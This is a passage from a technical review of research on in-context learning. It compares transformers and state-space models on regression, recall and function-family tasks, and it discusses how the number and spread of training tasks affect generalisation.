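Here θ is the unknown task vector, and ρ(s) is the position of the input that produced the output, either the current input or an earlier one. In the standard test bed, ρ(s) is always s.

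They measure performance by cumulative Bayes regret, which is the model's squared error minus the ideal Bayesian predictor's, summed over all T steps. If regret grows in proportion to T, the model keeps making avoidable errors however many examples it sees, whereas if it grows like √T, the average avoidable error per step shrinks towards zero.

The ideal predictor multiplies its current estimate of θ by the relevant input. Arda and colleagues break this down into three operations:

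- *Assembling evidence*: pairing each output with the input that produced it.
- *Maintaining a belief*: combining these pairs, with suitable weights, into an estimate of θ.
- *Addressing*: finding the input that the next prediction depends on.

They then vary ρ so that a different operation is the difficult one each time.

#### When the examples arrive in order

With ρ(s) = s, the only difficulty is maintaining the belief. Arda and colleagues compare one layer of linear attention with one layer of a state-space model whose update rule doesn't depend on the input. Both are limited to fixed weighting schemes, in which an example's weight depends only on how many steps ago it appeared. The paper proves a lower bound on regret, proportional to √T, for all such schemes. The state-space model reaches this bound, and linear attention's regret is at least 15% higher.

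Linear attention does best by weighting a window of recent examples equally. For single-number inputs, with a variance of 1 for both inputs and slopes and a noise variance of 0.25, the paper's formulas give a best window of only about 260 examples over 10,000 steps. Old examples remain as informative as new ones because θ never changes, but a longer window would make early estimates too small, since the weights can't adapt to how many examples have arrived. If each example had a weight of 1/10,000, the estimate after 100 examples would be about 1% of its proper size. The state-space model's weights fade exponentially, which is a better compromise between starting quickly and averaging out noise. Its regret is about 150 in this example, against 173 for linear attention.

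With more layers or suitable normalisation, both architectures can avoid fixed weighting, so this limit doesn't apply to practical models. Arda and colleagues treat it as a prediction about what such models learn most easily. They trained one-layer versions of a LLaMA-type transformer and Mamba-2 on two estimation tasks. In one, the quantity was constant, and the best estimate weighted all readings equally. In the other, the quantity drifted, and the best weights decreased exponentially with the age of the reading.

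On both tasks, the transformer learned flatter weights and Mamba-2 learned fading ones. Mamba-2's regret was 1.9 times the transformer's on the constant quantity, while the transformer's was 4.3 times Mamba-2's on the drifting one. Both gaps largely closed when Arda and colleagues changed only the initialization, biasing each model towards the other's pattern. Either architecture could therefore compute either pattern closely, and the differences came from the solutions reached in training. Each run had only 450 updates, so longer training might also have narrowed the gaps.

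#### When position identifies the input

In the next case, each output belongs to the input K steps earlier. One layer of linear attention has regret proportional to T, however wide it is and however much of the prompt it can access. It can retain both halves of each pair, but it can't match them and then average the results. Two layers can. One state-space layer is enough if it includes a short convolution that reaches back K steps. This component, which is standard in Mamba, combines the last few inputs.

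The state-space model needs less memory than attention as long as K is small compared with √T. It stores only the last K inputs and a running estimate, whereas attention of any fixed depth needs a window that grows at least as fast as √T to keep regret down to √T.

Arda and colleagues checked this on a nonlinear task, where the models predicted rewards that arrived 16 steps after the inputs that caused them. The two-layer models improved only once their first layer could cover 17 positions. Models were scored from 0 for ignoring the prompt to 1 for ideal prediction. The smallest transformer to score above 0.8 used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest Mamba-2 to do so.

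#### When content identifies the input

The last case is a regression problem that requires associative recall. Every input carries one of R labels, and each output depends on the most recent input with the same label. The labels come in random order, so a model can't find that input by counting back a fixed number of steps.

Linear attention now has regret proportional to T at any fixed depth, width and window length. Loose matching does little harm to the estimate of θ, because wrongly paired inputs and outputs average out over many examples. But the prediction needs one specific input, and linear attention returns a blend, like the 12.4 in the earlier example. Linear attention generalised well in the previous section because it was too simple to store a list of training tasks, but here the same simplicity prevents it from looking anything up precisely.

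With R candidate labels, softmax attention succeeds with a width proportional to log R. The state-space model has to keep the labels distinct, which takes at least about R/log R dimensions, and a number proportional to R is sufficient. Going from a thousand labels to a million doubles the width attention needs but multiplies the state-space model's requirement by hundreds. Attention therefore has an exponential advantage in width, but not in total memory, because it also has to store its window of past inputs.

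Jelassi and Wen's bounds are stated in bits, so they don't constrain the number of dimensions if each number in the state can have unlimited precision. Arda and colleagues' bound constrains the number of dimensions even then, but it applies only to state-space models in which only the first layer's updates depend on the input. Their tests on full architectures followed the same pattern. As R rose from 8 to 128, the smallest width at which the transformer scored 0.8 stayed between 10 and 24, while Mamba-2's grew rapidly.

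### An optimality theorem for state-space models

Zhang and Xing (2026) make a stronger claim in favour of recurrence in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*. In their tasks, a hidden quantity changes over time by a linear rule with random disturbances, and the model predicts the next noisy measurement of it. Each task has its own rule and noise levels. If these are known, the Kalman filter gives the best estimate by combining the previous estimate with each new measurement. Selective state-space models, whose updates depend on the input, use an update of the same general form.

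Their main theorem is that a selective state-space model trained on enough such tasks approaches the Bayes-optimal predictor as the prompt grows. The theorem assumes that the network is expressive enough and that training reaches the global optimum. The result depends mostly on these assumptions, because any architecture that met both, including a transformer, would approach the same predictor.

Their second theorem compares two methods when measurement noise has correlation α between successive steps. It shows that the predictor that treats the noise as independent has a larger excess error. The disadvantage grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − α²), which is about 5 at α = 0.9 and 50 at α = 0.99. Zhang and Xing use this predictor to represent transformers, on the theory that transformers learn in context by gradient descent on the pooled examples.

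But transformers aren't restricted to that method. Arda and colleagues cite a 2024 construction by Goel and Bartlett in which a transformer implements the Kalman filter. The theorem therefore shows that ignoring correlated noise hurts performance, but a model that uses attention doesn't necessarily ignore it. The test with the drifting quantity is better evidence for Zhang and Xing's preference, because it is a Kalman-filtering problem and Mamba-2 learned it more easily.

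### From what is possible to what training finds

The negative results hold for every pretraining mixture. If a recurrent model fails to recall a list of random pairs because the list contains more information than its state can hold, a narrow range of pretraining tasks did not cause the failure.

The positive results are much weaker evidence about trained models, because training may never find the solutions they describe, as with parity. Researchers chose the weights by hand for both the transformer that copies by lookup and the networks that reach √T regret. Arda and colleagues state that their analysis concerns what each architecture can represent, not what gradient descent finds.

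In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) study how gradient descent trains a simplified attention model to find the earlier item that matches a query and output the item after it. They prove that if training drives the error to zero, and certain technical conditions hold, the model selects the matching item more and more sharply. They don't prove that the error goes to zero, but full transformers learned the task reliably in their experiments.

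A language model can learn to recall far less than its architecture allows. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained single recurrent layers, each with as much state as one layer of their language models, directly on associative recall. Given 4,096 random pairs, a DeltaNet layer (the design that Gated DeltaNet extends) recalled 3,442 and a plain linear-attention layer 3,018. They then tested complete language models, trained on ordinary text, on repeating a passage of 2,048 tokens. Softmax attention predicted 95% of the tokens correctly and DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet did little better than it would have without seeing the passage. After further training on copying, it reached 99.8% at that length.

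DeltaNet's state was therefore large enough, but the model had not learned to use it from the training data. Only 1.7% of the tokens in a sample of the text completed a rare pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same context, so training on ordinary text does little to teach recall. During the last fifth of training, Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated some sentences within the text and gave more weight to predictions that benefited from distant context. These changes closed the gap in long-distance recall between all four recurrent designs they tested and a normally trained softmax model, but made general language modelling slightly worse.

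Coverage explains part of this result, since a change in training alone fixed the failure. But the softmax model had learned to copy from the same ordinary text with no extra training, so the architecture affected how much training on recall each model needed.

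## Experiments that vary the number and spread of training tasks

The most direct way to test the coverage explanation is to keep the model fixed and change only its training tasks. Researchers have varied both the number of tasks and how far apart they are.

### A finite pool of tasks

Raventós and colleagues compared trained transformers with the memorising and generalising predictors. They drew M weight vectors from an eight-dimensional standard normal distribution and generated every training sequence from one of them. Each sequence had 16 examples with new inputs and new noise of variance 0.25, so a model could memorise the tasks but not the sequences. The main model, an eight-layer transformer, trained on 128 million sequences regardless of M.

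With pools of up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor. It was close to optimal on tasks in the pool and much worse than ridge regression on new ones. As the pool grew, its predictions gradually approached those of ridge regression. It did far better than the memorising predictor on new tasks but worse on tasks in the pool, so it had not fully minimised its training loss.

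Raventós and colleagues tested whether these models hadn't trained long enough to memorise so many tasks by training on two and four times as many sequences from the same pools. With pools of 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra data moved the model away from ridge regression, as expected if it was still memorising. With 32,768 tasks or more, it moved the model closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. They call the crossover between these two ranges the task diversity threshold, where "diversity" means the number of distinct tasks.

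The threshold is therefore the number of tasks at which more training on the same pool starts to improve generalisation instead of harming it. Models start to cope with new tasks gradually, from about 64 tasks upwards, so this is a separate change. When training stopped may explain why Garg and colleagues got good results from only 10,000 vectors in 20 dimensions, a pool that would probably be below the threshold. Their model may have generalised well when they stopped training, and might have memorised more if they had continued. The comparison is rough, because they used a larger model and no noise.

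Even 32,768 vectors are sparse in eight dimensions. A typical new vector has length about 2.8, and its nearest neighbour in the pool is about 0.9 away. The transformer can't be using a smoothed version of the pool either. Raventós and colleagues replaced each point in the memorising predictor's prior with a small normal distribution and chose the width that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better than this smoothed predictor.

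When the pool of tasks was drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution, the transformer learned the optimal predictor for that distribution instead of ridge regression. It had inferred the distribution's general shape from a finite sample of tasks.

The test tasks that Raventós and colleagues call "fundamentally new" were not in the pool, but they come from the same distribution. Another of their tests also stayed within the range that this distribution covers. It used vectors halfway between two pool members, rescaled to a typical length, which are far from any single training vector. With 32 tasks in the pool, the transformer was no better than the memorising predictor at these midpoints, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression.

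### What sets the threshold

The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, from about 2^14 tasks in 8 dimensions to 2^15 in 16 and 2^16 in 32. By contrast, the number of tasks the memorising predictor needs grows exponentially with the dimension. With about a million tasks in the pool, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression at all three sizes, while the memorising predictor fell further behind as the dimension increased. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* also finds that higher-dimensional problems require more tasks.

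Weight decay lowered the threshold but also made the models less accurate, so a low threshold does not by itself mean that a model learns better. Model size had a less consistent effect. A smaller, four-layer transformer had a threshold between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks, and adding layers or widening the embeddings (the vectors that represent each item inside the model) raised it. In the eight-layer model, wider embeddings did not change the threshold, and Raventós and colleagues did not vary the depth.

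One explanation for the effect of size is that a larger network can store more tasks before it has to generalise. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence for this in two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains, random sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. Every training sequence came from one of K chains, each with its own table of transition probabilities. A model could predict the next state in two ways:

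- *By generalising*: it finds earlier occurrences of the current state in the prompt and averages over what followed them.
- *By memorising*: it uses the whole prompt to identify the chain, then retrieves that chain's transition probabilities from its weights.

Above a certain K, the memorising circuit apparently can't encode and retrieve individual chains reliably, and the model keeps the generalising circuit. Gibson and colleagues also found a lower threshold, which depends on how fast the two circuits form during training. A storage limit would explain why extra layers and width raised the threshold in the small regression model, but not why extra width made no difference in the larger one.

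Linear attention, which cannot store a list of tasks, is the extreme case. Its transition comes at about one task per dimension, which would be about eight tasks here instead of more than 16,000, although the studies define the transition differently. Letey and colleagues found that this transition persists when the training tasks vary more in some directions than in others, and that its position doesn't depend on the test tasks.

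### Training on part of a sphere

Goddard and colleagues tested transformers on tasks from a region not seen in training, using the sphere of task vectors described earlier. The vectors had ten dimensions and length 1, and each training region was a cap around one fixed direction. A 90° cap covers half the sphere, and a 180° cap covers all of it. They trained a ten-layer transformer on each of twelve caps, from 15° to 180°, with 50 examples per prompt and a new vector for every sequence, so the number of tasks was practically unlimited. They measured the error in five-degree bands across the whole sphere.

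Models trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and poorly outside it. For caps of about 120° or wider, the error was low and nearly the same at every angle, even close to the opposite pole, which is 60° from the edge of a 120° cap. With noise variance 0.25, the transition moved to about 135°. Models trained on caps of 45° or more already had some success outside them, so the change was not completely abrupt.

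These angles can be a misleading guide to the share of tasks covered. In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface is close to its equator, so a 120° cap includes about 94% of all tasks and a 45° cap includes less than 1%. In three dimensions, a 120° cap includes only 75%, but the transition still came at about 120°. The share of tasks in the training region therefore doesn't seem to determine where the transition happens.

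### Why Bayesian inference cannot explain it

A Bayesian learner whose prior is the training cap predicts with a weighted average of vectors in the cap. If v is the centre of a 120° cap, every vector in the cap has a component along v of at least cos 120° = −0.5, and so does any weighted average of them. The vector at the opposite pole has a component of −1, so the learner's estimate of it is off by at least 0.5, and the expected squared error is at least 0.25, no matter how many examples the prompt contains. Goddard and colleagues found that transformers trained on such caps did about as well at the opposite pole as inside the cap.

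The prior excludes these tasks, so the ability to learn them must come from a bias of the model or its training procedure. A broad enough prior might reproduce the transformer's behaviour, though Goddard and colleagues don't say which one. But that prior would describe the bias rather than the tasks the model trained on. Every model was a transformer, so their experiments also don't show whether the bias comes from attention or from gradient training.

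One possible reason for the transition is that a model trained on a wide cap gains little from specialising in it instead of treating all directions alike. Before it sees any examples, a model can guess the cap's average vector. In ten dimensions, this guess reduces the expected squared error by 58% for a 45° cap, 7% for a 90° cap and 0.1% for a 120° cap.

The measured performance fits this account. Given few examples, models trained on narrow caps did better than least squares on tasks from inside the cap, while models past the transition performed much like least squares. But when prompts were long, the model trained on a 15° cap did worse than least squares, even on tasks from its own cap. The account is incomplete, however, because the transition didn't move in three dimensions, where guessing the average of a 120° cap still reduces the error by 6%.

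### Number and spread together

To study both kinds of diversity at once, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models, four for each combination of twelve cap angles and ten pool sizes from 4 to 2,048 tasks. They counted a model as successful if its error was below 1% of the maximum possible, and found three regimes:

- With few tasks, models relied on in-weights learning and failed on new tasks both inside and outside the cap.
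- With many tasks from a narrow cap, models learned new tasks inside the cap but failed outside it.
- With many tasks from a wide cap, models learned new tasks anywhere on the sphere.

A model therefore needs both a wide cap and enough tasks to fill it. The boundary of the third regime ran diagonally, so the number of tasks a model needed depended on the width of the cap. The pool sizes aren't directly comparable with the threshold of Raventós and colleagues, who located it by how models responded to more data rather than by a fixed level of error.

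Adding dimensions raised the required number of tasks but did not change the required angle. Depth did not change the angle either, as transformers with two, three and ten layers all made the transition at about 120°. This is some evidence that the spread of tasks matters more than model size, but not much evidence about other architectures.

Goddard and colleagues found similar transitions in several variations of the experiment. In a classification task, where the model had to report only whether w·x was positive, the transition came at about 135°. They also replaced the linear rule with a small neural network, w₂·max(0, W₁x), which has 12 parameters. The transition came at about 60° when they drew all 12 parameters from one sphere, and at about 135° when they drew the two layers' parameters from separate spheres. The family of functions is the same in both cases, so the transition angle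 depends on how the researcher parameterises the tasks and is not a general measure of coverage.

In another test they restricted the inputs, rather than the weight vectors, to a cap and saw a less clear transition at about 105°. They also tested the linear models on vectors of other lengths. Models trained on caps of at least 45° generalised to vectors shorter than 1, which also goes beyond the training prior because every training vector had a length of exactly 1. They report success only for shorter vectors.

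### Does a small cap already cover every task?

The sphere experiments also have a less striking interpretation. Even a 15° cap contains ten linearly independent vectors, and every other vector in the space is a weighted sum of those ten. The training tasks therefore span the whole space, and in this sense the tasks on the far side of the sphere are less new than they look. If v is the vector at the center of the cap, the vector at the opposite pole is −v, and reversing the sign of every output turns a prompt for v into a prompt for −v.

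This interpretation is correct for linear attention. In the simplified formula given earlier, the prediction is proportional to the outputs in the prompt, so reversing their signs reverses the prediction. A linear-attention model trained on a cap of any width would have the same error at the opposite pole as at the centre of the cap.

When Goddard and colleagues trained transformers on narrow caps, the models failed near the opposite pole, so training tasks that span the space were not enough for them. A cap narrower than 90° contains no vector with a negative component along its centre. As with the slopes between 0 and 2, a model that would fit a negative component and one that always keeps it positive can therefore fit the training data equally well.

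Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, centered their theory on the span of the training tasks. They drew each training vector from one of several low-dimensional subspaces (lines, planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents through the origin), then tested on vectors that combine directions from different subspaces. These test vectors have zero or practically zero probability in training. Kwon and colleagues proved that, given long enough prompts, the best linear-attention model predicts them as accurately as the noise allows.

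The proof shows that, as prompts get longer, the model's estimate approaches the projection of the true vector onto the span of the training tasks. Suppose every training vector is three-dimensional and lies on either the first axis or the second. The model then recovers the test vector (1, 1, 0), although no training vector combined the two axes. For the test vector (1, 1, 1), its estimate is still (1, 1, 0), and more examples don't supply the missing third component.

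The theorem requires longer prompts for a wider mixture. For two five-dimensional subspaces without noise, it guarantees an excess error below 0.5, a tenth of the variance of the outputs, when prompts have more than 99 examples. For four such subspaces, the guarantee needs more than 189.

This result depends on linear attention learning only the covariance of the training tasks. Training on tasks from a single normal distribution with the same covariance would have produced the same model, so the model can't learn that no training vector combined two subspaces.

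A transformer with softmax attention could in principle learn that restriction, so its results are more informative. Kwon and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on two five-dimensional subspaces of a 20-dimensional space. With long enough prompts, its error was close to zero at every angle between the two. They also trained a transformer on prompts that each used a multiple of one of three cosine waves, and it learned sums of all three. These sums can be counted either as an unseen family or as an unseen region of the family of all weighted sums of the three waves.

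These transformers generalised across the span of their training tasks, while those trained on narrow caps did not. This may be because the subspace distributions are symmetric around zero, so each training vector is as likely as its negative, whereas a narrow cap covers only one side of the space. No experiment here isolates the effect of this symmetry.

### Outside the span

For a model trained on a single r-dimensional subspace and tested outside that span, on a subspace tilted by an angle θ, Kwon and colleagues derive an error of r·sin²θ plus the noise variance, even with unlimited examples. Without noise, the error at a tilt of 30° is a quarter of the maximum, which occurs at 90°. The six-layer transformer's error matched this formula once its prompts were long enough.

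A zero prior doesn't fully explain this failure, because the training vectors had a small variance (0.00001) in the directions outside the subspace. Since the outputs had no noise, that variance was enough for an ideal Bayesian learner to work out any vector exactly from 20 examples, but the transformer failed with 150.

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, tested the most extreme shift of this kind by training transformers on a ten-dimensional subspace of a 20-dimensional space and testing them on the ten orthogonal dimensions. Whether they restricted the inputs or the weight vectors, the transformers' error rose sharply in the unseen subspace, while least squares worked equally well in both. When they blended inputs from the two subspaces, the error rose gradually as the share from the unseen subspace grew.

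On the blended inputs, the transformer did worse than a version of least squares that ignored everything outside the training subspace, so projection alone doesn't fully explain its failure. Even on familiar prompts, its error was several orders of magnitude higher than that of least squares once there were more examples than dimensions.

Hill and colleagues also found that familiar prompts produce a characteristic pattern in the network's last layer. About 94% of prompts from the training subspace matched it, compared with 19% of those from the unseen subspace. For a model trained on the full space, more than 90% of prompts from either subspace matched that model's pattern. At least in this setting, one could use the network's internal activity to detect prompts unlike its training data.

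Goddard and colleagues suggest that transformers fail on tasks perpendicular to the training tasks because the dot product, the natural measure of similarity between two linear tasks, is zero. But models trained on wide caps succeed at the opposite pole of the sphere, where the dot product with the centre of the cap is even lower, at −1. The span of the training tasks fits both results better, since it includes the opposite pole but not the perpendicular subspace.

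Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, call the failure on tasks outside the span a fundamental limitation of in-context learning. Their evidence, a theorem about one layer of linear attention and experiments with small transformers, is too narrow to support a claim about all architectures. They also propose that the unfamiliar tasks on which other studies report success lie within the span, and that this explains the success. The results with narrow caps show that lying within the span is not sufficient for success in these transformers, though it may be necessary.

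### Diversity and the speed of training

The spread of tasks also affects how quickly a model learns. When a model is trained to learn in context, the loss often stays flat for a long time before dropping suddenly. Kwon and colleagues calculate how task diversity changes this plateau in linear attention, using an approximation for part of the dynamics. They compare two task mixtures that span the same directions. In one, every task comes from a single large subspace, and in the other, each task comes from one of two smaller subspaces that share some directions.

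With two overlapping subspaces, the shared directions appear in every task and the others in only half of them. The model learns the shared directions first. This strengthens a part of the network that all directions use, so the remaining ones follow quickly. If s is the fraction of each subspace that the two have in common, the main part of the training time changes by a factor of about

(1 + s) / (1 + √s).

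The factor is lowest at s ≈ 0.17, where it reduces the time by about 17%. Two eight-dimensional subspaces that share four directions give s = 0.5 and a 12% reduction. There is no reduction if the subspaces are identical or share no directions.

Kwon and colleagues saw the same two stages in a softmax transformer trained on a mixture of ordinary linear regression tasks and sparse ones that used only some of the input dimensions. The plateau ended when the model had learned the sparse tasks, which use the directions that both families share. The error on the ordinary tasks fell shortly afterwards.

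## Experiments on function families absent from training

Most of the tests in the previous section stayed within one family of tasks. Yadlowsky and colleagues also tested transformers on functions that belonged to none of the families in the training mixture. Based on these tests, they claimed that coverage matters more than inductive bias.

They used the same 9.5-million-parameter design as Garg and colleagues and trained each model on about a billion noise-free prompts. The functions came from four families:

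- *Dense linear functions* of 20 inputs, where every input has a nonzero weight.
- *Sparse linear functions* of 20 inputs, where only two weights are nonzero.
- *ReLU networks*, which are two-layer neural networks with 100 hidden units built from max(0, z).
- *Sine waves* of a single input, f(x) = β cos(2πωx), with a random height β and frequency ω.

Some models trained on one family and others on a mixture of two.

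### Choosing between trained families

The best way to learn a linear function depends on whether it is sparse. Sixteen examples can't determine the 20 weights of a dense function, but they are usually enough to find two nonzero weights if the learner assumes that the rest are zero. A model trained on both dense and sparse functions has to infer from the prompt whether that assumption applies, whereas a model trained on only one family can always treat functions from that family correctly without doing so.

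A model trained on an equal mixture of dense and sparse functions did about as well on each family as a model trained on that family alone. Unequal mixtures gave the same result, as did mixtures of linear functions and ReLU networks. The small differences faded after a few more in-context examples. The Bayesian theory predicts this, because an ideal learner's uncertainty about the family falls exponentially with the number of examples.

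Models did much worse on a function family they hadn't trained on. Those trained only on sparse functions did poorly on dense ones, and vice versa, although both are linear. Selecting the right family also required some model capacity. Yadlowsky and colleagues repeated the dense-and-sparse experiment with models of 0.2 million and 1.2 million parameters. Both were much less accurate than the full-sized model on sparse functions, but only the 0.2-million-parameter model was less accurate on dense ones.

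They then varied the number of nonzero weights in the test functions. With about three to seven, the predictions of the model trained on the mixture fell between those of the two specialist models. Transformers may therefore be able to blend the function families they were trained on. Yadlowsky and colleagues tested this idea on two families with less in common.

### A line plus a cosine

A model trained on an equal mixture of straight lines and sine waves learned new functions of either kind from a prompt. When the prompt instead gave examples from a weighted sum of a line and a cosine, the model's predictions were reasonable if one part dominated the sum. If both parts contributed substantially, the predictions were erratic and didn't follow the examples. A model trained only on lines drew roughly the line of best fit.

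These sums all lie in the span of the training functions, so this is another case where being in the span wasn't enough.

No line and no single cosine passes through all the examples, so such a prompt has zero probability in training. As in the earlier example with y = 4x, the training loss therefore doesn't determine the model's answer. The erratic curves show that this transformer's inductive bias didn't lead it to add the two functions together.

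Yadlowsky and colleagues also tested sine waves with frequencies that were rare in training. They drew the training frequencies from a gamma distribution with an average of 1, so fewer than 100 of the billion training prompts would have a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model still worked on moderately rare frequencies but failed as they became extremely rare.

This failure has a different cause, because the gamma distribution gives every positive frequency some probability. The measure of rarity used earlier, log(1/π), is about 21 at a frequency of 6 and roughly zero at a frequency of 1. An ideal learner could overcome that difference with a few more noise-free examples, but the trained model could not, presumably because such prompts barely affected its training loss. A training mixture therefore covers a task in practice only if the task comes up often enough to affect training.

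Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning "may be more closely tied" to coverage of the pretraining mixture than to inductive biases that create general abilities. Accuracy fell as the test functions moved away from the mixture, which supports the role of coverage. But all their models were transformers of the same design, so the experiments could not show whether architecture was a cause. A different architecture trained on the same lines and waves might have learned to add them.

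They also tried to bring the experiment closer to language modelling by dividing the numbers into bins and treating each bin as a token. The loss barely fell during training, so they could not repeat the tests on this model.

### Fitting the wrong family

In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for a pattern in such failures. They trained one transformer on linear functions, one on quadratic functions (weighted sums of the squared inputs) and one on ReLU networks, then tested each on the other two families. For comparison, they used gradient descent to fit a function from the training family, such as a linear function, to the examples in the prompt.

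Given enough examples of a quadratic rule, a transformer trained on linear functions did about as badly as the best linear fit. Yadlowsky and colleagues' model, which was trained only on lines, behaved the same way.

The transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions also showed double descent, a quirk of fitted models. Their error on an unfamiliar family peaked sharply when the number of examples equalled the number of inputs to each function (20), then fell again.

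A case with two input variables shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁² + x₂² and the examples are (1, 1) → 2 and (−2, −2.1) → 8.41. A linear function has two weights, so only one fits both examples, with weights of about 126 and −124. For the query (1, 0), it gives 126 instead of 1. With a single example, the learner can choose small weights that fit it. With many examples, no linear function fits them all, and the best fit again has moderate weights.

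The peak is good evidence that the transformer behaves like the fitted model, because we wouldn't expect a model that had learned the quadratic rule to produce it. But similar error curves don't prove that the transformer and the fitted model give the same answer to each query.

Wang and colleagues then trained a transformer on all three families and tested it on four others: square roots, cubes, sums of a linear and a quadratic function, and networks with a smooth S-shaped activation function. On each, it did about as well as the best specialist, which was always the one trained on ReLU networks. ReLU networks can approximate many kinds of functions, so a model's error on an unseen family seems to depend on how closely the best-suited training family can approximate it. Training on both linear and quadratic functions gave the model no clear advantage over the ReLU specialist, even on sums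 of the two.

They also analysed an ideal predictor trained on a mixture of linear task groups. It answers with a weighted average of the groups' predictions. After a prompt, the weights of two groups, a and b, have the ratio

(ratio in training) × exp(A + B).

A is positive when the prompt's inputs are closer to those of group a. Under mild conditions, B is positive when group a fits the prompt's outputs better.

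### Familiar rules with new labels

Large language models can sort film reviews into "foo" and "bar" when the examples use these words instead of "positive" and "negative". This looks like learning a new task, because the models probably never saw this labelling in training. Wang and colleagues argue that the models combine two familiar steps, finding an example with a similar meaning to the query and copying its label.

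They built an artificial version of this task. The model had to compute w·x, multiply it by 0.4 and round down to get a category number, then add a shift s to find the label's position in a fixed list. Both w and s stayed the same within a prompt but changed between prompts. They trained three transformers, one on shifts of 100 to 200, one on 100 to 1,000 and one on 100 to 2,000. On shifts of 3,000 to 3,100, which produced labels that none of them had seen in training, only the transformer trained on the widest range succeeded.

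Training on a wider range of labels helped the model handle new labels under the linear rule. It no longer helped when Wang and colleagues replaced that rule with a quadratic one, even though the correct label almost always appeared among the examples.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the same limit in Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters that stores each word as a vector. For each prompt, they drew a random linear mapping from word vectors to ten labels, and the model had to infer the mapping from examples. Its accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. It did much better when the prompt repeated the same ten word-label pairs and the model only had to look up the answer. A smaller transformer could do the mapping task after being trained on it, so they attribute Llama-3-8B's failure to the task's unfamiliarity rather than its difficulty.

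This conclusion may be premature. Llama-3-8B's word vectors have 4,096 components, so each mapping has about 41,000 unknowns, and a prompt with a few hundred examples leaves most of them undetermined. At that length, even a learner limited to linear rules might score little above chance. The comparison with the smaller transformer is fair only if its vectors were a similar size. The mapping is also unrelated to the words' meanings, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle an unfamiliar rule about meaning.

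In two other tests, Llama-3-8B's errors and successes fitted the pattern of selecting among familiar rules:

- *Reversed answers*: The examples paired each word with its antonym or French translation spelled backwards. The model more often reversed the query word itself, which is a simpler and more common operation. Language models read word pieces rather than letters, which may have added to the difficulty.
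- *Ambiguous sentences*: The examples sorted sentences by sentiment, type or location but used meaningless strings as labels. As the number of examples grew, the model became better at using the right criterion.

Other researchers have found that language models can identify who wrote private messages that were not in their training text. Wang and colleagues reply that the models may have trained on similar authorship tasks. That is plausible, but if any success can be attributed to a similar task in the training data, no result can count against the coverage explanation unless someone can search that data.

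### One combination opens up others

The line-and-cosine test did not show whether transformers can't learn sums or whether their training had never required it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* by adding a single kind of sum to the training data.

Two transformers trained on prompts that each used a multiple of sin x, cos x, sin 2x or cos 2x. The baseline model also trained on multiples of sin 3x, while the other also trained on sums of sin x and sin 2x. Both models had the same amount of data and the same number of function families. The table gives their average squared errors after 31 to 40 examples, alongside the error of random guesses within the functions' range.

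| Test functions | Baseline | Trained on one kind of sum | Random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single waves | 0.000024 | 0.000041 | 0.042 |
| Sums, on average | 0.049 | 0.0015 | 0.156 |
| sin x + cos x | 0.0017 | 0.0027 | 0.093 |
| All four waves | 0.184 | 0.0007 | 0.359 |

Including just one kind of sum in the second model's training reduced the average error on sums by a factor of about 33. Leaving that kind out of the average hardly changes the comparison, with an error of 0.051 for the baseline and 0.0017 for the second model. The exception to this improvement was sin x + cos x, where the baseline already did well. The second model had a slightly higher error on single waves.

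The same architecture learned sums after a small change to the training data, so the baseline's failure cannot have been due to an inability to represent or learn them. This favours the coverage explanation. But the second model never trained on cos x + cos 2x or on a sum of all four waves, and the training data didn't require it to treat them like sin x + sin 2x. An inductive bias must have helped it generalise to these sums, so the experiment also shows how much a bias can help a model generalise from a small amount of coverage.

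The baseline's failure also conflicts with Kwon and colleagues' experiment, in which a transformer that had trained on three cosine waves separately learned their sums. The transformer failed on these sums only when it had trained on just one of the waves. The two studies used different waves, and no experiment shows whether that explains the disagreement.

Products were harder to learn than sums. With no products in training, the average error after 31 to 40 examples was 0.020. It fell to 0.0052 with one kind of product in training, 0.0062 with two and 0.0022 with four. These averages again include products from training, but the error also fell on products absent from training. The error on sin x × cos 2x fell from 0.023 to 0.0022 when training included four other kinds of product.

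### Outside the range of the training data

A function can also be unfamiliar because its values are larger than any seen in training. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, trained more than 30 transformers on functions of the form f(x) = ax + b. In one set of experiments, a, b and x all lay between −5 and 5, so training outputs could only range from −30 to 30 (5 × 5 + 5 = 30). Given examples of f(x) = 9x, their largest model predicted well when the correct output was within that range. Outside it, the model's predictions stayed at about −30 or 30.

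The transformer was therefore limited by the size of the output, not by the slope. A Bayesian learner that knew the training range would never estimate a slope above 5, so it would answer at most 20 at x = 3. The transformer came close to the right answer of 27, a value within the range it had seen in training, even though the task was outside its training mixture.

Training on a wider range of coefficients reduced error when the test coefficients were widely spread, but slightly increased it when they were not. Naim and colleagues tested two six-layer transformers on lines with normally distributed coefficients. One was trained on coefficients with a standard deviation of 1, the other on coefficients spread evenly between −5 and 5. When the test coefficients had a standard deviation of 1, the models' squared errors were 0.00 and 0.02, respectively. When it was 10, the errors were 50 and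 15, compared with 129 for always answering zero.

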